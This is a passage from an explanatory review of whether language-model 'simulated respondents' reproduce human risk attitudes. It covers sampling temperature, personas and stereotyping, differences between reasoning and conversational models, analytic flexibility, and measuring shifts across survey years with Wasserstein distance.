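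If the sure sum scores 1 higher than the gamble, the model chooses the sure sum in 73% of runs at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. Its scores, which Buchanan and Foster treat as its preferences, are the same at all three temperatures.

A hundred runs at a temperature of 1 would therefore look like a population of 73 cautious people and 27 bold ones. If the 27 were real people with firm attitudes, most of them would gamble again on a second, similar question, and about 27% of the population would gamble both times. Independent runs of the model, however, would gamble both times in only about 7% of cases. Only differences between personas can represent differences between people, and only if the personas change the answers in the right way.

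Combining repeated answers also affects the results. Song and colleagues put each lottery to each simulated respondent three times and kept the majority answer. This removes some noise, but it also inflates the share of the more likely answer. A simulated respondent with a 73% chance of taking the sure sum would be recorded as taking it 82% of the time. Real respondents answer once, so majority voting could make a simulated population look more cautious than real people with the same preferences.

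Researchers can instead ask the model to state what share of people would choose each answer. In an example from *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), the model might respond to a question about trust in vaccines with shares of 70%, 20%, 5% and 5% for the four possible answers. The alternative in that study was to sample five single answers, which can represent a 5% share only as 0% or 20%. Researchers can also read the model's internal probabilities directly, but *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that these are usually concentrated on far fewer answers than real opinion is. The methods can differ even on which answer is most common, and *Speak vs. Know* (2026) aims to measure this conflict.

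A language model gives more varied answers when it states what share of people would choose each option than when it is asked repeatedly for a single choice. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B where air travellers would fly. Repeated single choices were concentrated on very few destinations, while one stated distribution covered many. The comparison treated the stated distribution as the benchmark, so it does not show that stated distributions are more accurate. When a model states what share of people would gamble, it draws on what it has learned about people, possibly including published results, but its simulated respondents may not gamble at the rate it states.

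Whatever the method, models tend to reproduce people's average behaviour better than the differences between them. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on economic games and personality questionnaires. General-purpose models predicted the average response better than models trained specifically on behavioural data, but understated how much people differ. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that models simulating shoppers roughly reproduced which conditions made people buy more, but not how widely the quantities varied or how extreme some were.

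### Are models more cautious than people?

GPT-4o's simulated respondents were more cautious than the real ones in all four cities that Song and colleagues studied. The table gives the average γ for each.

| City | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |
| Dhaka | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Sydney | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |

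GPT-4o's answers rank the cities from boldest to most cautious in the same order as people's answers do, but this order could come from the lotteries alone, rather than from anything the model learned about each place. Nanjing and Dhaka each had their own set of lotteries, and only Sydney and Hong Kong shared a set, with different stakes. The Dhaka respondents were also all taxi drivers, so they are a poor sample of the city.

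o1-mini was closer to indifference in every city. It is a reasoning model, which means that its developer trained it to work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4o is a conversational model, and the prompt told it to give its choice without any explanation. This difference seems to matter a great deal. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested GPT-4o and four other models on 9,831 choices between gambles for which they had records of what people chose. They asked the models to predict one person's choice, to predict the share of people choosing each gamble, or to make the choice themselves.

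When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning before predicting a person's choice, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with picking the gamble that pays more on average. People's real choices had a correlation of 0.48. When GPT-4o made the choice itself, again with written reasoning, the correlation was 0.90. Without written reasoning, its predictions were much more erratic, with a correlation of 0.28. An analysis of GPT-4-Turbo suggested that it ignored the probabilities in some problems. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, and these predictions were closer to people's real choices than its predictions for humans were.

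GPT-4o was much too cautious in one study and close to indifferent to risk in another. The difference may come partly from the written reasoning and partly from the choice of gambles. People tend to take long shots but avoid gambling when they could have a good sum for certain. A respondent who always picks the option with the higher average payoff will take a sure 6 over a 1% chance of 500, where many people would gamble. That respondent will also take an 80% chance of 100 over a sure 75, where many people would choose the sure sum. Compared with people, the respondent looks timid in the first case and bold in the second, so the overall result depends on how many gambles of each kind the researcher includes.

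The split between reasoning and conversational models appears across many developers. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people on three pairs of gambles, presented in many ways. The leading reasoning models' choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with choosing the gamble with the higher average payoff, while the leading conversational models' correlations were below 0.5. No leading model's choices had a correlation above 0.42 with people's. Among open models, versions trained for mathematical reasoning behaved like the leading reasoning models, and their ordinary counterparts behaved like the conversational ones, so Ge and colleagues suspect that this training causes the split. If they are right, social attitudes are not needed to explain o1-mini's lower figures.

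Conversational models in that experiment also changed their choices more than people did when the order of the options changed, or when the same gamble appeared as a loss instead of a gain. Replacing the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs made every leading model's choices more like people's, perhaps because the models no longer had a simple sum to work out.

In Okada and colleagues' foraging game, where players also have to learn the odds, the gap between the model and people was small. Llama-3.3-70B had an average θ of 0.65 over a hundred runs without a persona, compared with 0.74 for 764 people. θ varied less across the model's runs than across people, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.33. In the last 60 rounds of solo play, the model chose safer locations than people did, and predators caught it in 24% of rounds, compared with 33% for people. It also earned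 slightly more per round, so its safer choices may reflect better play as well as caution.

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tried to separate disliking danger from overestimating it. Six models and 100 people flew a simulated drone, assessed patients and invested money, first rating the danger from 0 to 100 and then deciding what to do. The researchers isolated attitude to risk by comparing decisions made at the same perceived danger. The models fell within a narrow band near the human average, while people ranged from very cautious to very aggressive. Six models would span a narrower range than 100 people even if both came from the same population, but the models were also very repetitive. At a given level of perceived danger, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same decision more than 99% of the time.

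*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* tested people and a single set of 29 models with several measures of risk preference. In one task, people described dilemmas from their own lives and rated two replies, a bold one from the model Grok 4.20 and a careful one from GPT-5.6 Terra. The models rated the same kind of pairs. The table shows averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

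| Measure | People | Models | More cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOSPERT, 1 to 7 (*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*) | 3.03 (0.72) | 2.67 (0.31) | Models |
| Average value given up to avoid a gamble for $10 (same study) | $0.41 (1.59) | $0.18 (0.16) | People |
| Preference for bold over careful advice, −2 to 2 (same study) | −0.45 (0.96) | −1.35 (0.31) | Models |
| θ in the foraging game (Okada and colleagues) | 0.74 (0.33) | 0.65 (0.19) | Model |

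Even the direction of the gap depends on the measure used. In the $10 gambles, the most common score among the models was a loss of about 17 cents. A respondent who always chooses the option with the higher average value, and takes the sure sum in a tie, gets the same score. Most of the models' apparent caution there comes from the whole-dollar steps in the price list. The models often treated these gambles as maths problems with a right answer. With prizes of $1,000 or more, they gave up 32% of the average value, compared with about 4% in the $10 gambles, although the gambles with larger prizes also included some with a very small chance of winning.

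If the size of the prize affects models in this way, constant relative risk aversion does not describe them well. The comparison between Sydney and Hong Kong would also be harder to interpret, because GPT-4o's greater caution in Hong Kong could be a response to payoffs in the hundreds and thousands, instead of the single and double digits used for Sydney.

The spreads for models in the first three rows of the table are differences between 29 models answering as themselves, and the spread in the last row is between runs of one model, so none of them measures differences between simulated people. Sun and colleagues and Ge and colleagues did not use personas to create a population either. Nor did Buchanan and Foster, who found all 12 of their models risk-averse in choices between investments. Most of the evidence on models' caution is therefore about the assistant, and simulated people might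 or might not be as cautious.

### Do questionnaire answers predict choices?

A researcher can test whether simulated people have absorbed a new risk norm by asking them how willing they are to take risks, but only if their answers are connected to what they choose.

In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, models with higher DOSPERT scores gave bolder advice on people's dilemmas and preferred bolder advice from others. DOSPERT scores accounted for about 28% of the differences between models in the advice they preferred, but less than 2% of the differences between people. Models' lottery choices predicted neither the advice they gave nor the advice they preferred. Claude Opus 5 rated rafting at high water 5 out of 7, yet advised taking a certain $30,000 over a 1% chance of $10 million, which is worth $100,000 on average. This mismatch may partly reflect the difference between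 a taste for adventure and a taste for financial risk, also seen in the weak correlations between human measures.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested the connection between self-reported risk-taking and behavior in four small open models. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal calculations to push its output in some direction. They built some patterns from descriptions of adventurous or bold people, others from a model's own past choices in a task, and others from direct instructions to take or avoid risks. They then measured the effect on answers to two questionnaires, including DOSPERT, and on behavior in the balloon task and a card game in which each card turned over may bring a gain or a large loss.

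Patterns built from descriptions of people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but did not change the choices in any. Patterns built from past choices changed choices in all 16 tests, but they had weak and inconsistent effects on the questionnaires and barely carried over from one task to the other. Direct instructions affected both questionnaire answers and choices, but about two-thirds of their effect on choices disappeared once the researchers removed simple cues such as a push towards larger numbers. The researchers could also make a model describe itself as bold while it chose cautiously, or the other way round, by combining two patterns with opposite signs.

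These findings do not contradict the link between DOSPERT and advice. One study compared different models, while the other changed a single model and observed the effects. Advice, being written text, may also be closer to a questionnaire answer than to a decision about how far to pump a balloon. The second study is more worrying for simulated respondents, because a persona prompt is also a description of a person. Kocielnik and colleagues report a similar pattern when they used prompts instead of steering. A persona could sound like a cautious retiree on a questionnaire and still choose lotteries exactly as the model would without the persona.

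### How the researcher's choices change the result

Translating the prompt can change the result more than replacing people with a model does. In Nanjing, GPT-4o's γ was 0.357 with an English prompt and 0.951 with a Chinese one. That difference of 0.59 is more than twice the gap between the English result and the human figure of 0.130. Most of the original respondents in Nanjing and Hong Kong had answered in Chinese, but Song and colleagues found that the Chinese prompt moved the model's results further from theirs in every case.

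Buchanan and Foster found that moving an investment to a different place in the list could change how strongly a model preferred it, as could adding a third investment that was worse in every respect. The models' rankings mostly stayed the same, so the effect mattered most when two options were nearly equal in value, which is the point price lists are designed to find.

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, shows how much such choices can change the results. He re-examined an influential 2023 study in which simulated Americans had reproduced the links between people's backgrounds, political views and voting. The simulated and real patterns had a correlation of 0.72. Cummins tried 66 reasonable combinations of model, temperature, prompt style and amount of personal information. Of these, 53 gave enough usable answers to analyse, and their correlations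 ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. The highest came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, at an unusually high temperature.

In another test, Cummins used 252 combinations of settings to estimate the correlation between two psychological scales that 85 people had completed. The human correlation was 0.26, and the simulated ones ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The small sample accounts for some of the error, since one random half of the people predicted the other half's correlation about as badly as the simulations did. But settings that did well on one measure often did poorly on another, so a researcher cannot find the best combination once and reuse it. Neither test involved risk, though nothing suggests that simulations of lottery choices would be more reliable.

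Cummins recommends that researchers decide before any simulation what the simulated sample is for, which human data it has to match and how to score the match. They should then run every reasonable combination of settings and publish all the results, not only the best. To select one combination, they should use half of the human data and then test it on the other half. When Cummins tried this on the 85 people, the error in the estimated correlation rose from 0.003 in the first half to 0.381 in the second. With 500 people in the voting study, the result changed much less, falling from 0.877 to 0.804.

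For risk attitudes, the plan also has to specify the lotteries, prize sizes and language, which should all match the human survey. Researchers need to decide whether the model may reason before it answers, how many runs each persona gets and how to combine them. They should reverse the order of the options in half the runs, as *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* did. They also need a rule for discarding unreliable models or answers, since that study excluded 25 of its original 54 models for weak economic reasoning or inconsistent answers. Above all, they should not adjust the prompt until the simulated average matches a recent survey and then present the match as a sign that the model absorbed current attitudes.

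### Why a gap in average caution fits every account

If a researcher did all this and GPT-4o's simulated respondents in Sydney still scored 0.97 above the real ones, the gap could have come from absorption, a timid stereotype, a remembered trend towards caution, recall of experiments with more cautious participants, or post-training.

Finding that simulated people take more risks would also not show whether a model reflects changing attitudes or repeats stereotypes. o1-mini's lower figure for Hong Kong could arise because the model learned a norm of greater risk-taking, reproduced the textbook answer or calculated averages. Even a perfect match could result from two errors that cancel out.

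A single measurement cannot separate the effects that contribute to it. Let h be the caution of the people in the survey, a the change in society's attitudes that the model absorbed, and b the caution that post-training added. If the model's figure is h + a + b, then a + b = 0.97 in the Sydney result, which fits a = 0.97 and b = 0 as well as it fits a = 0 and b = 0.97. Repeating the measurement with more respondents would make the estimate of a + b more precise but would not separate a from b. However, if b is about the same for everyone the model simulates, subtracting one simulated group's figure from another's, or one year's figure from another's, cancels it.

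## Checking whether personas act out stereotypes

Comparing simulated men with simulated women cancels out any caution that the model adds equally to both, leaving the difference it makes between the sexes. That difference could come from absorption or from a fixed stereotype, which are hard to tell apart because many stereotypes are partly true.

### How a label becomes a simplified person

A prompt such as "woman, 70" leaves out nearly everything that affects how someone handles risk, including her savings, health, old job and temperament. The model's answer therefore depends on what its training text associates with her age and sex. Text about 70-year-old women and risk probably deals more with falls, fraud and pensions than with motorcycling. Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models*, had models fill in questionnaires such as DOSPERT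 while playing various roles. They treat the results as a measure of how the model portrays each group, which may differ from how the group behaves.

A simulation can exaggerate a difference even when the model has learned the right proportions. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men prefer a sure sum to a gamble, and the model's probabilities match these figures exactly. If researchers sample answers from those probabilities, the simulated gap is 20 percentage points. If they always take the most likely answer, every simulated woman takes the sure sum and every simulated man gambles, so the gap is 100 points. Researchers should therefore check the probabilities, where they can, before concluding that the model has learned a stereotype.

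A stereotype can also be right on average. *The Cultural Geography of Choice* (190researchblog) summarises worldwide survey results in which women are more cautious than men in most countries and willingness to take risks usually declines with age. A model that crudely portrays women and old people as timid will get the direction of these differences right in most surveys, and in some years it may get their size right too.

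### Sex and age

The largest gaps between men and women appear when researchers ask a model directly what a person is like. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* had two small open models classify the risk attitudes, as investors, of 400 invented personas, half of them women and each described in about 125 words. Llama-3-8B labelled 44% of the men and 4% of the women risk-loving, and 24.5% of the men and 94.5% of the women risk-averse. OLMo-2-7B labelled 66% of the men and 4.5% of the women risk-loving.

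The study has no human answers to the same question, so its results can only be compared roughly with real people's. If willingness to take risks follows a bell curve within each sex, the shares of Llama's male and female personas that are risk-averse imply a gap of about 2.3 standard deviations between the average man and the average woman. OLMo's shares imply the same gap. It is about five times as large as the real gap in the Dutch and German panels that Dohmen and colleagues studied, which was a little under half a standard deviation.

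Some of this excess may come from the method. The researchers always took each model's most likely answer, which exaggerates differences, as described above. The personas may also have contributed. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote them to fit the kind of person who would ask particular financial questions, and one is a young male software engineer interested in day trading. If Qwen gave such interests to men more often than to women, the difference in the two models' answers could come from the life stories rather than the person's sex.

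The gap between men and women shrank when the models had to make choices. Llama put an average of $6.33 out of $10 into a share fund when playing a man and $5.11 when playing a woman, with the rest going into US government bonds. OLMo's averages were $7.13 and $6.50. Age made more difference than sex for Llama, which invested $6.51 as people in their twenties and $4.31 as people in their fifties. In a third test, the models chose between gambles and sure sums, and their choices as men and as women were practically identical. The exponent that describes attitude to risky gains was 1.218 for Llama's men and 1.219 for its women. The researchers suggest that the task may have been too complex for the models. A model can still describe women as timid even if it doesn't choose more timidly when playing one. Similarly, Kocielnik and colleagues found that steering models with descriptions of bold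 people changed their questionnaire answers but not their choices.

The study then trained models to express the risk attitude that suits each persona. It took the target attitudes from the same kind of classification, which labelled almost every woman as risk-averse. A model trained on those targets would learn the exaggerated gap between men and women as correct.

In lottery tasks, the effect of a persona's sex depends on the model. Mazyaki and colleagues found that some models, including DeepSeek Reasoner, chose more cautiously when given a female persona. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that DeepSeek Reasoner did so consistently over 35 trials for each sex. Because the trials repeated the same label, they show that the model's portrayal of a woman is stable, but they don't measure how much women differ from each other.

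The broadest test is *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences*, which repeated the Global Preference Survey with simulated respondents. This is the 76-country survey that Kotschy and Sunde used. *The Nature and Predictive Power of Preferences*, by Sunde and co-authors, describes the original survey and reports that preferences differ even more between individuals than between countries. To simulate it, researchers gave eight models the age, sex, location and self-rated cognitive ability of about 70,000 of the real respondents, then asked the survey's questions, mostly in the local language. The survey measures attitudes to risk with a self-rating from 0 to 10 and a series of choices between a gamble and a sure sum.

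All eight models matched the direction of the real sex difference in risk-taking, and seven matched the survey on age. Five of the eight were from OpenAI, whose models had shown almost no sensitivity to sex in the study by Mazyaki and colleagues. The self-rating may explain the discrepancy, since it resembles the direct questions that produced the largest gaps in the study of investors.

These group differences account for most of what the models got right about individuals. When a model's predicted willingness to take risks was one point higher, the real person's was 0.21 points higher on average. After adjustment for sex, age and cognitive ability, the figure fell to 0.03. Much of this fall was inevitable, because the prompts contained little else about each person. They also named the country and region, but that seems to have helped very little, since adjusting for country alone left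 the figure at 0.21. The study concludes that the models reproduce differences between countries poorly. One would expect this if the models applied much the same picture of women and old people everywhere.

### Wealth, and personas that come with instructions

Simulated investors with different incomes can resemble real ones fairly well. Fedyk, Kakhbod and Li (2024) surveyed people and GPT-4 about investments and found a correlation of 0.7 between real and simulated preferences by income, sex and age. Men and high earners rated stocks more highly among both real and simulated investors. Without a persona, GPT-4 answered mostly like a young man with a high income, so adding demographic labels corrected a bias. GPT-4 could have matched the real answers by absorbing investors' actual attitudes, or by repeating a stereotype of rich investors that happens to be accurate.

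*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026) reports a much more dramatic result. Dubedy had GPT-4.1 play a slot machine as a rich, middle-income or poor person, for up to 50 rounds per session. The poor persona played 37.4 rounds on average and the rich one 1.1. Dubedy explains the difference by prospect theory, according to which people avoid risk when ahead and seek it when behind, and writes that the model behaved this way "without being instructed to do so".

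But the prompts did contain instructions about risk. The rich persona had $10,000 and the goal "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk." The poor persona had $50 and the goal "Take calculated risks to improve your financial situation." On average, players broke even on one of the three machines and lost 30 cents of every dollar bet on another. A player with the rich persona's goal should avoid both machines, however much money they have.

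Dubedy replies that the behaviour went beyond the prompts. The prompts did not specify how long to play, or that the poor persona should call its strategy risk-seeking in about 85% of rounds, but this only shows that GPT-4.1 filled in the details of an instruction. A researcher could test whether the goal caused the behaviour by swapping the personas' goals. If a rich persona with the poor persona's goal also played for dozens of rounds, the goal would be responsible, but if it still left after one round, the cause would be the wealth label or the starting balance.

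The pattern may also be unrealistic. The survey results that 190researchblog summarises show that people with higher incomes are *more* willing to take risks, the reverse of what GPT-4.1 did. Slot machines could be an exception, but Dubedy had no human players for comparison.

A risk attitude written into a persona can change a model's choices far more than a person's measured risk attitude predicts theirs. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, players act as companies racing to develop AI and choose each round whether to work safely or unsafely. Unsafe work brings faster progress and more immediate money but raises the chance that the winner loses everything. Before playing, 341 people chose among gambles that ranged from safe to risky. Their choices had almost no correlation (−0.015) with how often they later worked unsafely. Every group, from the most cautious to the boldest, chose the unsafe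 option between 49% and 62% of the time.

The researchers also gave models one of six risk personas, from very cautious to very bold. Switching from the most cautious persona to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50.5 percentage points in GPT-5-nano, the least affected of seven models, and by 98.3 points in GPT-5.6 Terra. The increase could be very abrupt. When GPT-5.4-nano was leading a race with three to five players, it chose the unsafe option 3% of the time under the two most cautious personas and 96% of the time under the two middle ones.

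The human correlation is probably an underestimate. Bagaïni and colleagues put the reliability of gambling tasks at about 0.25, which would roughly halve any true correlation. Still, with 341 players, the correlation before correcting for this is unlikely to be more than about 0.09 even allowing for chance, so the true one is unlikely to be much above 0.18. A person's attitude to gambles barely predicts how they play this game, but a model with a bold persona plays boldly because it was prompted to. If a researcher labels older personas "risk-averse" and then finds they avoid risk, the result is not evidence of what the model learned about older people.

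### Getting the average right but not the individuals

Personas could also have a less direct effect, making some simulated people respond more strongly than others to the same situation. Zhu and colleagues tested this in their three foreign-policy experiments, which repeat human experiments published in 2022 by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer and his colleagues. One uses the epidemic problem, framed as lives lost or saved. Another tests whether more deaths in a military incident make people more likely to see it as deliberate, and the third tests whether people like a proposal less when it comes from an adversary.

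With personas built from the real participants' survey answers, GPT-4o reproduced the average human result in all three experiments, showing a clear effect in the first two and none in the third. Without personas, it produced an effect in the third experiment that people had not shown. When simulated participants discussed the problems in groups, the effects were in the same direction as in human groups in five of six comparisons.

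Zhu and colleagues then examined 108 possible links between a participant's characteristics and the strength of the response. The human and simulated results matched in 91 cases (84%), but in all of these neither showed a reliable link. Six links appeared only among people and 11 only in the simulation. A model that produced no links at all would have matched the human results in 102 cases (94%).

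Personal characteristics may have had little effect in the human experiments, leaving few real links for GPT-4o to reproduce. With 108 tests at the usual threshold, about five links would appear statistically significant by chance even if no characteristic mattered, so the six found in humans could be due to chance. The 11 simulated links are harder to attribute to chance because there are about twice as many as expected, although the tests are not independent. Some of them may reflect assumptions about who is easily swayed that do not fit the real participants.

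The simulated answers were also a poor substitute for those of missing people. Zhu and colleagues drew human samples in which some groups were overrepresented, then used GPT-4o's answers to correct the estimates. The correction reduced the error in 41% of draws, but on average it made the estimates worse. If a survey of risk attitudes lacks older women, adding simulated ones is therefore unlikely to help.

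### Comparing the gap and the spread with people's

To check for a stereotype, an investigator should start with personas described only by a group label, give them all the same goal, and ask them a question from an existing survey of people. The investigator should then divide the simulated gap between two groups by the gap in the survey. A ratio of 1 means the simulated gap is the right size, and 2 means it is twice as large as the real one. The investigator should also divide the spread of answers within each simulated group by the spread within the real group. If the model is using a stereotype, this second ratio should be below 1.

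Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, compared simulated political opinions with real ones, both between parties and within them. They gave three models the age, sex, race, education, party and ideology of respondents to three American surveys. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the real gap, while the spread within each party was 0.41 to 0.91 times the real spread. When they compared two separate samples of real people, both ratios were close to 1, so chance does not explain the difference.

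The newest model in the study, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, had the most extreme figures, 2.2 for the gap and 0.41 for the spread. Its simulated parties were about five times as far apart as real ones, relative to the differences within each party. Opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and care for veterans, were also too closely correlated, so a simulated respondent's party predicted nearly all of their opinions. Attitudes to risk may be less distorted, since people less often write about them as part of a group identity, but the same calculation would be needed to check this.

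Within-group spread can also shrink because different personas give similar answers. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, created 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each and had eight models use them to answer a personality questionnaire that 2,058 Americans had also answered. The Americans' answers were spread fairly evenly, while those from most of the models formed separate clusters. One model trained for role-play gave the middle answer 84% of the time. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 hardly helped.

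Xiao and colleagues also compared personas described as high or low on a personality trait. In the models that followed these descriptions best, the answers of the two groups differed by more than six standard deviations, whereas real groups usually differ by 0.1 to 0.5. The comparison is a little unfair because the personas were extreme by design and real groups are mixed, but it shows that a word in a prompt can easily produce a caricature.

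Some attributes have less influence. When the models introduced themselves in character, they mentioned the persona's gender 89% of the time and country 86%, but age only 30% and social class 23%. The models may therefore portray a 70-year-old woman without reflecting her age, at least in free text. In moral dilemmas, the persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the differences between answers, so the models were not sorting people into political camps as they did in Bang and colleagues' surveys.

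The two ratios are therefore most informative together. If the gap is too large and the spread too small, the model is probably portraying a stereotype of each group rather than individuals. If the spread is too small but the gap is not too large, the model may be giving everyone nearly the same answer. General caution from post-training could also cause this. Xiao and colleagues tested no leading commercial models and no base models, so their results cannot show how much of the collapse comes from post-training.

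### Do fuller life stories help?

A common objection is that bare labels lead to stereotypes and that a detailed persona would behave more like an individual. To test this, a researcher can give the model only each real respondent's age and sex, then add that person's life story, and calculate the gap and spread ratios each time. If the bare labels were causing the stereotyping, adding the life stories should bring both ratios closer to 1.

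Richer personas help in some cases. Zhu and colleagues built personas from survey answers and a written summary of the person. In two of the three experiments, these personas brought the variety of answers much closer to the human level than using no persona did, but they made little difference in the third. The personas in *The Chameleon's Limit* collapsed despite having 26 attributes, and the 125-word descriptions in the study of investors did not prevent a gap of 44% to 4%.

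Bang and colleagues found that backstories, instructions to avoid stereotypes and higher temperatures weakened the excessive links between opinions, but mainly by making each persona answer more randomly. They checked this by questioning the same personas twice. Real people mostly gave the same answers when asked again ten days later, but with these remedies, the Qwen model's personas were only 33% to 59% as consistent as real people. When the researchers forced the personas to answer consistently, this improvement disappeared.

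Giving each persona lasting differences from its group worked better. Bang and colleagues assigned each one a level of interest in politics, a set of values, and some issues on which it was more liberal or conservative than others in its party. On one survey, this brought Qwen's consistency to 95% of the human level. Its error in reproducing the links between opinions was 1.68. The other personas at similar consistency had errors of 2.24 to 2.54, while the error between two samples of real people was 1.10. The gains for GPT-6.1-Sol were only partial. A similar method for risk might give some simulated older women a lasting taste for adventure, in the proportion that surveys find.

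This would make a better simulation but a worse test of absorption. If the researcher supplies the right proportion of adventurous women, the simulated population will match the real one because of the prompt, whatever the model learned from its training text. A life story that mentions skydiving or a gambling debt creates the same problem. Personas used to test absorption should be detailed enough to describe an individual but leave out anything that reveals the person's attitude to risk. Their life stories should come from real people, since a model that writes the stories can put its own stereotypes into them.

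### Groups that defy their reputation

The gap and the spread can't show whether a model is repeating a stereotype if the stereotype is accurate, so the investigator needs a group whose reputation is wrong. One way to find such a group is to ask the model directly how cautious various groups are, as in the study of investors, and look for answers that disagree with a good survey. The model is acting out a stereotype if its simulated choices for that group match its own description, and has learned something more accurate if they match the survey.

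Wealth is a promising test for stereotyping. According to 190researchblog, richer people tend to be more willing to take risks than poorer people in the same country, yet average willingness is often lower in more developed countries. A model that applied the same rule about wealth to individuals and countries would get one of these patterns wrong. In the simulated Global Preference Survey, models did much worse on differences between countries than on differences between individuals, which suggests that they are more likely to get the country pattern wrong.

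Sex differences could provide another check, because the stereotype does not hold for every kind of risk. Zeytoon-Nejad found a possible exception among students for uncertain purchase prices, but researchers would need to confirm it with many more people before using it to judge a model. They should also prefer results that few people have written about, because a well-known exception may be in the model's training text.

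### When the real gap changes

The most direct evidence against a fixed stereotype would be a simulated gap between age groups that changes when the real one does. An ordinary persona prompt can't provide this evidence because it gives an age but no birth year, so a 35-year-old could have been born in 1955 or 1985. A better test would compare at least three personas: a 35-year-old born in 1955 and answering in 1990, a 35-year-old born in 1985 and answering in 2020, and a 65-year-old born in 1955 and answering in 2020. If the model gives the two 35-year-olds the same answer when real ones differed, it is probably using a general picture of 35-year-olds that ignores the period. The next section examines whether models can use dates properly.

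In this invented example, surveys ask 35-year-olds to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. In 1990 the men average 6.0 and the women 5.0. By 2020 the men's average has fallen to 5.75 and the women's has risen to 5.25, so the gap has halved. The table compares the survey gap with the gaps simulated by three imaginary models. The number in brackets is the simulated gap divided by the survey gap.

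| | 1990 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Model that absorbed the change | 1.0 (1) | 0.5 (1) |
| Model with a fixed stereotype | 1.0 (1) | 1.0 (2) |
| Model that absorbed the change but doubles every gap | 2.0 (2) | 1.0 (2) |

A researcher with only the 1990 survey would find the stereotyped model perfectly accurate. With only the 2020 survey, the researcher would see that it exaggerates the gap between the sexes, but could not distinguish it from the model in the last row, which learned that the sexes had become more alike but overstated the remaining difference. Always choosing the likeliest answer could produce that kind of exaggeration. The researcher needs both surveys to tell these models apart, because the stereotyped model's gap stays the same from 1990 to 2020, while the other model's gap shrinks in proportion to the real one.

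Real survey data would also contain sampling error. If answers within each sex have a standard deviation of 2.4 points and each survey includes 500 men and 500 women of the right age, the margin of error on the gap is about 0.3. The real gap in 2020 could then be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, and a simulated gap of 1.0 could be between 1.25 and 5 times the real one. The fall from 1.0 to 0.5 would be only just detectable. Few surveys have 500 men and 500 women of about the same age at both dates, so the investigator will usually have to combine several ages or surveys. The investigator should report the gaps as well as the ratios.

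## Asking the model about different years

An investigator can test whether a model reflects changing attitudes to risk by asking it the same question about the same population twice, changing only the year in the prompt. The investigator then compares the change in the model's answers with the change that surveys recorded among people. Measuring the change also removes any caution that post-training adds equally to both answers.

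The two largest studies of this kind ask the model to state the full distribution of responses. One prompt might ask what percentage of people in France in 2010 would have chosen each of five answers, and a second would ask the same about 2020.

### Measuring the size and direction of a change

In this invented example, a survey asks people in two different years whether their willingness to take risks is low, medium or high, and a model estimates the answers for each year.

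| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, earlier year | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| People, later year | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Model, earlier year | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| Model, later year | 33% | 44% | 23% |

The normalised Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two response distributions are when the answers have an order. It is the total number of steps people would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other, divided by the largest number possible. To turn the first row into the second, 10 people in every 100 would move from high to medium and 15 from medium to low, which makes 25 steps. The maximum is 200 steps, if all 100 people moved two steps each, so the distance is 25/200, or 0.125.

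The formula gives the same result. If F(j) is the share of people choosing answer j or a lower one, and there are K evenly spaced answers, the distance between distributions p and q is

W(p, q) = [ |F_p(1) − F_q(1)| + … + |F_p(K−1) − F_q(K−1)| ] / (K − 1)

Among people, the share answering "low" rises from 0.20 to 0.35, and the share answering "low" or "medium" rises from 0.70 to 0.80. The human shift is the distance between these answers, (0.15 + 0.10)/2 = 0.125. The model's shares rise from 0.30 to 0.33 and from 0.75 to 0.77, so the model shift is (0.03 + 0.02)/2 = 0.025. The ratio of the model shift to the human shift is 0.2, so the model's answers changed one fifth as much as people's did.

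The distance has no sign, so a model that moved equally far towards boldness would get the same ratio. To check the direction, the investigator compares the changes in the cumulative shares, which in the example are (0.15, 0.10) for people and (0.03, 0.02) for the model. Their cosine similarity is 1 when the changes are in proportion, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Here it is 1, so the model moves in exactly the right direction but not far enough.

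Checking each year separately could easily miss this error, because the model's answer is only 0.075 from the survey result in the earlier year and 0.025 from it in the later one. But the model's answer for the earlier year is closer to the later survey result (0.05 away), so both of its answers describe the later population better than the earlier one.

### Nearly the same answer for both years

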